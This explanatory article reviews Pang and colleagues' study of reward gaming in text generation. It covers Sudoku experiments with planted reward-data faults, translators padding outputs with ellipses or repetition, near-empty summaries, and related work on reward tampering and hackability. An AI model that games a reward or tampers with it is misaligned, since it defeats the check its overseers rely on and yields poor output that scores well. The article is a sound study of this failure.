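# "Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation": the 2023 study by Pang and colleagues

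## Training text generators on learned rewards, up to 2022

Conditional text generation means producing an output text from an input text, such as a translation of a sentence or a summary of an article. One way to train a text generator is reinforcement learning, in which the generator produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) studied what can go wrong when the reward function is learned from human annotations. They found that a reward function can be almost perfectly accurate on held-out annotated data and still lead the generator to produce bad text, because training makes rare bad patterns more frequent if the function overrates them.

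Three of the five authors, Richard Yuanzhe Pang, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, worked at New York University in ML², a group for machine learning on language that He He helped lead. The other two, Thibault Sellam and Ankur Parikh, worked at Google. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) had introduced *BLEURT*, a neural model that learns from human ratings to score generated text. One of the study's experiments uses BLEURT as the reward and shows a translation model gaming it, so Sellam and Parikh were reporting a fault in their own metric.

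Pang and colleagues posted the paper to arXiv on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and revised it in February and June 2023. In the final version, they cite ChatGPT as a product of the same class of training method. They presented the paper orally on 12 July 2023 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Toronto. They call it a discussion piece, and its experiments use small specialized models, not large language models.

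### The three-step recipe

The standard way to train a generator is maximum likelihood. A generator writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability it gives an output is the product of the token probabilities. Training uses pairs of inputs and reference outputs, and adjusts the generator to make the references as probable as possible.

*Learning from Rewards in Text Generation*, a doctoral dissertation (Pang, 2024), describes a mismatch between training, which fits the generator to each sample in the dataset, and evaluation, which usually scores the input and output together, often by human judgment. The references may be mediocre, and a generator that matched them perfectly would reproduce their faults. Another mismatch is that the generator continues the beginnings of reference texts during training but has to continue its own text in use. Some tasks also have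 few references, and rating a summary is often less work than writing one.

The recipe that the study examines tries to train on the judgment directly:

1. People annotate outputs. They rate them, mark the errors in them, or pick the better of two outputs for the same input. The result is the reward data.
2. Engineers fit a reward function to the reward data, so that it predicts what the annotators would have said about new text. It stands in for the true reward, meaning the quality that people want, which is too expensive to measure at every training step.
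3. The generator trains by reinforcement learning on a separate dataset, the task data. This step needs only the inputs, since the reward function scores whatever the generator writes.

In their conference talk, Pang and colleagues gave an example from translation. Experts had marked "advantageous" and "revolutionary base area" as errors in a machine translation containing the words "state-owned enterprises and advantageous private enterprises entered the revolutionary base area". Words inside a marked span are labeled 0 and all other words 1. The reward function learns to predict these labels, and the translation model then trains to write words that the function predicts are correct. These labels are appealing because they show which words are wrong, while a reference sentence only gives one acceptable translation.

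### The objective and its gradient

In the third step, training tries to maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y) - \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{MLE}}(y \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the generator, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning. The input is $x$, the sampled output is $y$, and $R(x,y)$ is the total reward that the learned function gives to $y$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over sampled outputs.

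Everything after the minus sign is the KL penalty, named for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the difference of logarithms. The model $p_{\text{MLE}}$ is the maximum likelihood model from which reinforcement learning starts, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the generator is penalized for moving away from it. If the generator gives some output a thousand times the probability that the starting model gave it, the difference of logarithms is about 6.9. For a reward that runs from 0 to 1, the resulting penalty is large with $\beta = 0.1$, where it is 0.69, and negligible with $\beta = 0.01$.

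Pang and colleagues tried coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1 on Sudoku and between 0.01 and 0.25 elsewhere, and kept the one that gave the highest learned reward on validation data. They acknowledge that this choice makes reward gaming more likely, and say they wanted to demonstrate the effect. They also note that a larger coefficient may give a lower learned reward and a higher true reward.

To climb this objective they used REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy gradient algorithms. Leaving the penalty aside, its update follows

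$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\hat{Q}_t - b_t\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

The output has $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. The estimated return $\hat{Q}_t$ is the sum of the rewards from token $t$ to the end of the output. The algorithm subtracts a baseline $b_t$, roughly the expected return, from $\hat{Q}_t$. In several experiments, the study uses two versions of the baseline: the average reward over the past 50 updates, and a value function that learns to predict the return from the input and the tokens written so far. The update raises a token's probability if its estimated return is above the baseline and lowers it if the return is below. The baseline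 makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

Neither formula includes the true reward, so Pang and colleagues argue that the choice of algorithm does not matter. The newer algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) guards against sudden collapses of the reward during training, but it does not distinguish deserved high rewards from undeserved ones. The argument is sound, but they did not run PPO, so the study does not show how fast or how badly PPO would have gamed the same rewards.

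### What counts as gaming

Researchers commonly use the term "reward gaming" to mean that the learned or hand-written reward rises while the true reward falls or stays flat. Pang and colleagues use it a little more broadly, for cases where the generator converges to high rewards during training but its text is poor and shows undesirable patterns.

Pang and colleagues avoid the more common term "reward hacking" because it also covers reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets out the distinction. Gaming exploits a reward function that wrongly gives high reward to some behavior, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the function. For instance, a flaw in the video game Super Mario World lets a player execute arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher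 score. The two problems need different fixes, because making a reward function more accurate doesn't stop an agent that can overwrite it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) deals with tampering and excludes gaming, while Pang and colleagues study gaming and exclude tampering. The exclusion matters little for their work, because a small translation model that can only output tokens has no access to the code that scores them.

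### Earlier cases

In the best-known case of gaming, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

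In that case the reward was the game's own score. A reward learned from people is not necessarily harder to game. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned that a learned reward function may be vulnerable if it takes pathologically high values along even one dimension of its input. An experiment on Atari games, reproduced in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, supported this warning. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the actual game score fell sharply.

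Pang and colleagues found little earlier work on reward gaming in text generation. Their main precedent is a negotiation bot from *Deal or No Deal?* by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017). Two agents chat about how to divide books, hats and balls, and each earns the value of the items it gets, up to 10 points. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human dialogues and then practised by reinforcement learning. The reward counted only points and had no term for intelligible English, and when both agents kept learning, their conversation diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore froze one of the agents and added an imitation update after every four reinforcement learning updates.

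Even then, the gains depended partly on the practice partner. Against the frozen imitator it had practiced with, the trained agent's average score was 7.1, compared with 5.4 for an agent that had only learned to imitate. Against people, it scored 4.3, compared with 4.7, because fewer of its negotiations ended in a deal. The case is an imperfect precedent, though, because its reward was not learned from annotations.

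*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a summarizer on a reward learned from human comparisons. They found that optimizing that reward too far produced summaries that people judged worse. Gaming of learned rewards in text generation was therefore already documented, but the literature lacked an account of which faults in the annotations cause it.

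Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt asked whether more capable agents game their rewards more. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, COVID policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game) and varied the agents' size, training time and other resources. In one traffic task, the goal was a short average commute, but the faulty reward was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp permanently so that highway traffic never had to slow down. As agents became more capable, the true reward fell for five of the nine faulty rewards, and for four of these it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size. With one of the Atari rewards, however, more capable agents scored higher on both the faulty and the true reward. In most of the tasks, gaming occurred even though the two rewards were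 strongly correlated.

### How much the theory rules out

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

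$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

One reward function is hackable with respect to another if some change of policy raises the reward under one and lowers it under the other. If a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, a reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it is higher for a clean attic than for a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner values more.

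The robot in this example has only eight possible policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one is trivial (it gives every policy the same value) or both rank all policies identically. The same is true over just the policies that come close to the best achievable reward. But for any finite set of policies that differ in behavior, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

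Pang and colleagues summarize this as saying that non-trivial unhackable pairs do not exist in theory, which omits the exceptions. The theorem also does not apply directly to their generators, because a network the size of their Sudoku model, with 43,000 parameters, can represent only a small fraction of all possible policies. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they call their definition arguably too strict because it counts a pair as hackable even when the two rewards disagree only about some elaborate behavior that training would never reach.

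*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later defined hackable rewards in a way closer to what a practitioner would check. A proxy reward is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, but the policy that maximizes the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. For a text generator, the obvious base policy is the maximum likelihood model.

### Accuracy on the wrong texts

Theory therefore does not settle whether a given learned reward is safe to train on. The natural check is to measure the reward function's accuracy on held-out reward data, and the experiments test an argument that this check can be badly misleading. In a workshop talk also titled *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, He He (2023) argued that held-out accuracy measures the function's error on the distribution of texts in the reward data, whereas training depends on its error on the texts the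 generator currently writes, a distribution that changes with every update.

A reward function can be much less accurate on a generator's outputs than on held-out texts. Suppose, hypothetically, that it wrongly approves a bad pattern found in one of every thousand held-out texts. This mistake lowers its accuracy on those texts by a tenth of a percentage point. If the generator later puts the pattern into eight of every ten outputs, the same function will be wrong about roughly eight in ten of them.

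The generator drifts toward bad text that the reward function overrates, because each update makes that text more probable and so more common in the next round of samples. The generator must produce the overrated pattern at least occasionally to begin with, since REINFORCE can only reinforce what the generator samples. If the function instead underrates good text, the generator only misses some good options.

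Pang and colleagues identify three ways in which a reward function comes to overrate bad text:

- Systematic annotation errors: annotators mislabel a whole group of texts in the same way, say by carelessly marking all long paragraphs as effective, and the function learns the mistake as a rule.
- Naturally occurring spurious correlation: some feature that does not make text good happens to accompany high scores in the reward data, as it would if every translation containing "united nations" happened to be a good one.
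- Covariate shift: the generator starts to produce kinds of text that the reward data hardly cover, where no annotation constrains the function's scores.

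## Three faults in the reward data, tested on Sudoku

These causes are hard to separate in real text, because a translation dataset contains many accidental correlations at once and only people can judge whether a translation is good. Pang and colleagues therefore ran their controlled tests on Sudoku, where they could plant one fault at a time in the reward data and check any output exactly with a short program.

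A valid Sudoku is a 9×9 grid of the digits 1 to 9 in which no row, column or 3×3 box contains a digit twice. Written out row by row, the grid becomes a sequence of 81 tokens. The input is the first part of a valid grid, with a length chosen at random from 36 to 80 cells, and the generator has to write the rest. An output succeeds if the completed grid is valid. The reward function is a small classifier that estimates the probability that the whole grid is valid. If those estimates were right, an average reward of 0.85 would mean that about 85% of the grids were valid.

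### Annotation errors

In the experiment on annotation errors, the reward data contained one million grids, half labeled valid and half invalid. Of the grids labeled valid, 500 (0.05% of the data) were actually invalid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. In their conference talk, Pang and colleagues compared these errors to annotators marking every text that contains "according to Wikipedia" as truthful.

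Apart from this fault, Pang and colleagues built the reward function carefully. They made 300,000 of the invalid grids by swapping two cells of a valid grid, which leaves errors harder to spot than those in a random grid. Another 100,000 had cells missing, because the generator can stop early and might otherwise have earned high rewards for short outputs. The reward function was 99.3% accurate on the test split. In a separate check on grids ending in 7, it rejected all 1,000 incomplete grids but accepted all 1,000 full-length invalid ones.

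The test split could not reveal this fault. It held 50,000 grids, a twentieth of the data, so it contained about 25 of the mislabeled ones. These carried the same wrong label that the function had learned, so its answers on them counted as correct. Even if all 25 had counted as mistakes, accuracy would have dropped by only 0.05 percentage points, and the function was already wrong on about 350 other test grids. A bigger test split with labels from the same annotators would have missed the fault too. Finding it would have required rechecking the labels of grids ending in 7 or looking at the generator's output.

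A generator trained by maximum likelihood on the 500,000 grids labeled valid, including the 500 bad ones, succeeded 74.7% of the time. Under reinforcement learning, the average reward rose above 0.8, but the success rate stayed below 15% throughout training. About 85% of the outputs ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the references. A second run, with the other version of the baseline, gave similar results. The talk's phrase for this result, "total generation failure", slightly overstates it, since some of the grids were still valid.

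Training greatly reduced the quality of the generator's output for a small gain in reward. A generator that succeeds 74.7% of the time should earn a reward of roughly 0.75. Training raised the reward to about 0.85 but replaced most of the valid grids with invalid ones. The valid grids disappeared because the pattern conflicts with the task. Once the rest of a grid is fixed, at most one digit fits the last cell, and in the references that digit was almost never 7.

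Later work with language models suggests that this conflict matters a great deal. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on decimal arithmetic and planted errors in the program that checked the answers. When the program approved any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and mostly still did the arithmetic correctly, but they stopped improving too early because they were already getting full reward. When it approved any answer containing "python", they learned to write code followed by an arbitrary number as its output, and performance collapsed. Gupta and Joshi (2026), who review 58 studies of automatic checkers in *Checking the Checkers*, report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with an error-free checker. Ending a Sudoku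 grid in 7 is like writing "python", because a generator can hardly do it and still get the answer right.

The review also helps to explain how so much damage could occur when only 0.05% of the labels were wrong. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. A model can learn to write a 7 if doing so triggers a wrong reward, but it cannot learn to trigger a random error. In one study they cover, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without any flips. Some models tolerate fewer errors, and one with 8 billion parameters collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped.

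However, the Sudoku fault was unusually easy to exploit. Every grid ending in 7 had the wrong label, and the reward function accepted every such grid in the check. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments, the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. So annotators who mislabel half of some group of texts may do far less harm than the Sudoku result suggests.

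### Naturally occurring spurious correlation

In the next experiment, all the labels were correct. Pang and colleagues trained a reward function on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. In a valid grid, the last nine numbers, which form the bottom row, never repeat. A grid with no repeat there can still be invalid, since the other rows, the columns and the boxes must also be right. In these data, though, the absence of a repeat predicted validity almost perfectly, because 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeat in the bottom row.

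That percentage is what chance would produce. Nine random digits are all different with probability 9!/9⁹, or about 0.09%, so on average fewer than 200 of the 200,000 invalid grids would have no repeats in the bottom row. A rule that checked only the bottom row would classify more than 99.9% of the dataset correctly. The reward function's 99.9% test accuracy is therefore no evidence that it had learned to check the rest of the grid.

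The generator's outputs over the first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning were as follows, with the average reward in brackets:

| Bottom row | Valid grids | Invalid grids |
|---|---|---|
| Has a repeat | 0 | 13,053 (0.670) |
| Has no repeat | 9,638 (0.999) | 123,645 (0.983) |

The top left cell of the table is empty because a repeat makes a grid invalid. Of the grids without a repeat, 92.8% were invalid, and their average reward was only 0.016 below that of the valid ones. A difference that small does little to train the generator to get the rest of the grid right. Across all outputs, the average reward was about 0.96, but fewer than 7% of the grids were valid.

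The bottom row can only be part of the explanation, because the function gave the 13,053 grids with a repeat an average score of 0.670. If it had simply learned to reject repeats, it should have scored them near 0, as it must have done for nearly all the random grids in the test split. This is probably because the generator's grids look very different from random ones. Each begins with at least 36 cells copied from a valid Sudoku, and the reward data contained no grids that start well and go wrong later.

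The table also has no figures for the generator before reinforcement learning. A generator trained to imitate valid grids probably already produced few repeats, so the table is weak evidence that reinforcement learning made non-repetition more common. It is much better evidence that the reward function failed to separate the valid texts it scored from the invalid ones.

### Covariate shift

To test covariate shift, Pang and colleagues used 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids that all ended in 1. They made the invalid grids by swapping cells in valid ones between 1 and 20 times. The labels were again correct, but the data included no grids ending in 2 to 9.

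The reward function was 96.5% accurate on the test split. It wrongly accepted one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, so most of its test errors must have been of the less dangerous kind, rejecting valid grids. But it accepted 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other digits. During reinforcement learning, the reward rose above 0.8, while fewer than 10% of the outputs were valid.

The figure of 659 does not generalize. Nothing in the data pushed the function toward accepting or rejecting these grids, and after another training run it might have rejected most of them. Pang and colleagues likewise write that the function "may or may not" give such outputs a high reward. They do not report how many of the generator's outputs ended in digits other than 1, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from grids the data did not cover.

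### Whether the causes are distinct

The three experiments look less separate when compared by what was missing from their data. In the bottom-row experiment, the reward data had almost no invalid grids without a repeat in the bottom row, and the generator then wrote grids of that kind. This fault could equally be called a gap in coverage. Adding a few hundred thousand near-miss grids, like those in the annotation-error experiment, would have both broken the correlation and filled the gap.

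The annotation-error experiment also overlaps with covariate shift. Deleting the 500 mislabeled grids would leave a dataset in which no grid ends in 7, which is the covariate shift design with a different digit. A reward function trained on that dataset might also have accepted many invalid grids ending in 7. Pang and colleagues do not report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the failure the wrong labels caused. They probably did matter, since the function accepted 100% of such grids, compared with 66% in the covariate shift experiment. But the two functions learned from different kinds of invalid grids, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

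There is still a useful difference between the patterns themselves. He He's group drew it in a paper on text classifiers from the same period. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe a feature by two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were removed from a text that has both.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with neither would produce the label.

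Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the degree that it is insufficient to determine the label. Whether a grid ends in 7 is irrelevant to its validity, so a good reward function would ignore it. A bottom row without repeats has a probability of necessity of 1, meaning that no grid can be valid without it, so a reward function that ignored it would be less accurate. Joshi and colleagues found that deleting a necessary feature from a classifier's internal representation significantly hurt its performance, while deleting irrelevant features worked. Unlearning the bottom-row rule would not have helped the reward function in that experiment, which needed to learn the other rules.

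More annotation of the same kind would eventually fix the fault caused by missing grids, but not the one caused by careless annotators, who would go on approving grids that end in 7.

### Small generators and a weak penalty

All the Sudoku generators had 43,000 parameters, and in the annotation-error experiment the one trained by maximum likelihood failed on a quarter of its inputs. That weakness is part of why gaming increased the reward. A valid grid gets about the same reward as an invalid one ending in 7, so the generator gains from the loophole only on puzzles it cannot solve. In the traffic task that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied, by contrast, blocking the ramp got a higher reward than merging properly, and larger networks gamed the reward more. It is therefore unclear whether a larger Sudoku generator would have gamed the reward more or less than this one.

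The KL coefficient β may matter even more, since Pang and colleagues chose whichever of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 gave the highest learned reward. If the starting generator ended 0.1% of its grids in 7, as its training data did, raising that share to 85% requires a KL divergence of at least 5.4. That minimum divergence subtracts 0.54 from the objective at β = 0.1, 0.27 at β = 0.05 and about 0.05 at β = 0.01. If the starting generator already received a reward of about 0.75, gaming added only about 0.1. On these assumptions, gaming improves the full objective only at β = 0.01. This rough calculation suggests that a stronger penalty might have prevented this collapse. Pang and colleagues do not give the Sudoku results separately for each coefficient.

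Pang and colleagues set out to show that reward gaming exists in conditional text generation, and they leave how easily it happens to future work. Later results suggest that this varies a lot. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a language model judged answers to mathematics problems and 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge approved. In another study, on programming tasks, the tests let some wrong programs through, which raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged.

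### Why low error gives no guarantee

In all three experiments, the reward function made few errors on average but many on the outputs that training selected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats this as a general problem of optimizing an estimated reward.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put a number on it. They study a simpler setting, in which a fixed generator proposes outputs and an algorithm uses an imperfect reward function to choose among them. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward function's average squared error on the generator's own outputs, and compare the algorithm's choices $\hat{\pi}$ with those of some better policy $\pi^*$. The coverage coefficient is

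$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed generator. If the better policy always gives an answer that the generator produces one time in a thousand, $C$ is 1,000. Huang and colleagues proved that for any algorithm there are cases in which

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2},$$

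where $J$ is the average true reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a squared error of 0.001, the shortfall is at least 0.03 when $C$ is 16, the smallest value the theorem covers, and at least 0.25 when $C$ is 1,000. The same small error can thus be harmless or serious, depending on how rarely the generator produces the good answers. This is a worst-case result. It says that low error cannot guarantee a good policy, and it does not say how often a bad one will result. Nor does a shortfall against $\pi^*$ mean that the output got worse than it was at the start, as it did on Sudoku.

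In practice, a reward model's accuracy does partly predict how well a generator optimized against it will do. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models with 8 billion parameters on the same preference data, with a different share of labels flipped for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and optimized a generator against each of the other nine. They then measured how much of the achievable gain in "true" reward the generator had obtained, which is related to the policy regret defined in earlier theoretical work by Fluri and colleagues and others. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and this result was 0.75 when the reward model only picked the best of several outputs, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning with PPO, which they ran without a KL penalty. Reward models of similar accuracy could still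 lead to quite different generators. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, so they did not test the kind of systematic error that caused the problems on Sudoku, and accuracy may well be a poorer guide there.

Larger reward models still misjudge some text outside their training data. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading models with 8 billion parameters give random text low scores, but that optimization can find gibberish they score above answers written by GPT-5.

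## The translation and summarization experiments

Besides the Sudoku tests, Pang and colleagues ran three experiments with real annotations. They trained a Chinese–English translator on a reward for each word, a summarizer on a reward for faithfulness, and a German–English translator on BLEURT. In each case they noticed a pattern spreading through the outputs and then looked for its origin in the reward data. This gives weaker evidence about causes than planting a fault does. The evidence about quality is also weaker, because they didn't have people rate the outputs.

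### A reward for each word

The annotations for the Chinese–English experiment follow MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a scheme in which experts mark error spans in a translation as minor or major. The texts were news and TED talks, translated by systems that had entered the yearly WMT translation competition and, in some cases, by humans. If a translation had more than five errors, the experts marked only the five most serious.

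For the end of the sentence about the revolutionary base area, the marks and the resulting word labels are:

| Word | entered | the | revolutionary | base | area | of | south | jiangxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' mark | none | none | major | major | major | major | minor | minor |
| Label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The labels drop the distinction between minor and major errors. They also count some wrong words as correct, because errors beyond the fifth in a translation are unmarked.

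The reward function began as a copy of the translation model. Pang and colleagues removed the restriction that hides later words from the copy, so that it could use the whole sentence to estimate the probability that each word is error-free. That probability is the word's reward. In one passage they describe the reward as the probability that the word is *erroneous*, but this must be a slip, because it contradicts their definition and their plot. In the plot, ellipses ("...") receive rewards close to 1, and the experts seldom marked ellipses as errors.

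Only 0.3% of the annotated examples contain an ellipsis, according to He He's workshop talk, and the experts left 98.3% of the ellipses unmarked. During reinforcement learning, the total reward rose and ellipses spread to more than three quarters of the translations. BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a reference, was 23.1 for the maximum likelihood model and did not exceed 21.0 in any reinforcement learning run.

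In other runs, each with a newly trained reward function, the translator overused different words and phrases. In one, it overused "conduct", a word that makes up 0.01% of the annotated tokens and is error-free about 95% of the time. When the reference translation described 66 countries and regions reporting evidence of Zika transmission, the model wrote that they "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". In another run, "in accordance with" became frequent. Pang and colleagues suspect that a model kept from using one such phrase would start using another, and their conference slides illustrate this with a game of whack-a-mole. They did not test this, but the variety across runs makes it plausible.

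Pang and colleagues also do not report how many outputs contain "conduct". All three of their printed examples contain the phrase "been able to conduct", so the reward function may have scored that phrase too highly, rather than the word itself.

### What an error-free rate of 98.3% is worth

Most words in these translations are error-free, so 98.3% is less striking than it looks. Pang and colleagues do not give the overall share of error-free words, but *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) reports that 87% of the 2.79 million tokens in the Chinese–English MQM data from the same two years of the competition were error-free.

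Against that base rate, an ellipsis is a real signal, since it is about an eighth as likely as the average token to be part of an error (1.7% against 13%). "Conduct" is a much weaker signal, at 5%. If the average error-free rate is 87%, many ordinary words probably do as well as "conduct" or better, and most of them did not become unusually common in the output. Pang and colleagues found the word in the outputs first and then looked up its error-free rate. A more convincing test would have ranked all words by that rate and checked whether the top ones increased the most in the output.

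The base rate also suggests that the reward function was weak to begin with, unlike the one for Sudoku. He He's talk gives its accuracy as about 80%, but a function that approved every word would be right 87% of the time on data like those of Rei and colleagues. The two figures may come from different splits of the data, and a function can be useful while scoring below the base rate if its training gives extra weight to errors. Still, detecting wrong words in Chinese–English translations was hard for everyone. Rei and colleagues had the best result in the 2022 competition, and their predictions reached a correlation of only 0.36 with the experts' labels.

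Summing the rewards may explain the ellipses better than the correlation does. The reward for a translation is the sum of the rewards for its words, so an extra ellipsis adds nearly 1 to the total even if it contributes nothing to the meaning. Suppose the starting model put an ellipsis in 0.3% of its translations, as in the annotated data. Raising this to 80% requires a KL divergence of at least 4.1, which gives a penalty of 0.41 at the coefficient of 0.1 used here, while the added ellipses raise the average reward by about 0.8. On these assumptions, gaming raises the net reward despite the penalty. Averaging the reward over the words would remove most of this incentive. Pang and colleagues do not report how long the translations became, which would help show whether the model was padding them.

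### Summaries of two tokens

The summarization experiment uses a task introduced in *AgreeSum* (Pang, Lelkes and colleagues, 2021). The input is a cluster of about four news articles on the same event, and the summary should contain only information that every article supports. Five annotators judged each of 7,750 article-summary pairs on whether the article contained all the information in the summary. By majority vote, it did for about half of the pairs.

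Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on these judgments and used it as the reward. The classifier reached 79% accuracy on held-out data. Over 90% of the trained summarizer's outputs were at most two tokens long. They present this as a case of covariate shift, because the shortest summary in the reward data has seven tokens and the classifier was therefore never trained to score such short text.

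However, a two-token summary asserts almost nothing, so almost any article would support it, and a careful annotator might well say so. Pang and colleagues concede that the articles technically entail these near-empty summaries. More annotations of the same kind would then not have helped, because the reward gave no credit for being informative, which the task also requires. Pang, Lelkes and colleagues had met this problem in 2021, when they found that summaries "degenerate heavily" if the entailment reward is used without a second component that favors human-like language.

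Reward gaming still happens with newer rewards. In *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a generator writes scientific abstracts that must match a list of attributes, such as the research area and the organism studied, and a judge model checks each attribute separately. After reinforcement learning, one output was a very short sentence that touched on every attribute, and it scored 8 out of 8.

A faithfulness reward can also work well. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained summarizers on BBC news articles. Their reward was the log-probability, according to an entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters, that the article supports the summary. They combined it with a KL penalty toward the starting model. For their largest summarizer, also with 11 billion parameters, the version with the weaker penalty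 changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article, according to raters | 27.3% | 56.6% |
| Captures the main points, according to raters | 61.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to raters | 35.0% | 61.0% |
| Comprehensible, according to raters | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Supported by the article, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 94.7% |
| ROUGE-2 (word pairs shared with the reference) | 22.8 | 20.0 |
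| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 |

The classifier labeled far more summaries as supported than the raters did, but the gap was about the same before and after training. The share labeled as supported rose by 31 percentage points for the classifier and 29 for the raters, so nearly all of the gain was real. However, in a sample of 60 summaries that switched between unsupported and supported during training with the stronger penalty, 27 had dropped a detail such as a place or a time. The lower ROUGE score may not mean the summaries got worse, since raters found only 23.6% of the reference summaries to be supported by their articles.

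With the same settings, a summarizer with 220 million parameters gamed the reward by writing summaries half as long as the references, while one with 770 million barely changed the length of its summaries. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model assigns lower probability to uninformative summaries, which makes the KL penalty more effective against them. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, larger networks gamed the reward more. The AgreeSum summarizer had 406 million parameters, between those two sizes. Its classifier was also much smaller, and Pang and colleagues chose their settings for the highest learned reward, so the comparison cannot isolate one reason for the different outcomes.

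### Repetition under BLEURT

The third experiment used a compressed version of BLEURT, with about 30 million parameters, as the reward. BLEURT compares a translation with a reference, so this reward, unlike the other two, requires reference translations for the task data. Training with this reward raised the German–English translator's average BLEURT score on the test set from 63.9 to 65.5.

Pang and colleagues then looked only at source sentences longer than 180 tokens, and measured repetition as

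$$\text{rep} = \frac{\text{three-word sequences that already occurred in the translation}}{\text{all three-word sequences in the translation}}.$$

For instance, "and then you know and then you know" contains six three-word sequences, of which the last two repeat earlier ones, so its repetition is 2/6, or 33%. The reference translations of the long sources average 12% repetition. The translator's outputs became steadily more repetitive during training, and their BLEURT scores rose. One output with 39.7% repetition starts as a list of fictional orphans and foster children and ends in a loop of "and then, you know".

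Only 58 (0.02%) of the 247,157 rated translations used to train BLEURT had a repetition above 40%, and about 0.01% were longer than 180 tokens. BLEURT did not penalize heavy repetition. During the first 45,000 training steps, long translations with more than 40% repetition scored 42.7 on average, and those with less than 20% scored 42.3.

BLEURT did not clearly reward repetition either. A difference of 0.4 points is only a weak incentive, and both averages are far below the overall test score. The comparison also mixes early and late outputs. Because scores and repetition both rose over time, the repetitive translations come disproportionately from later steps, when scores were higher for whatever reason. At any given step, BLEURT may have scored repetitive translations slightly lower than the others. Repetition could then have spread as a side effect of training on shorter sentences, and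 the reward did not prevent it.

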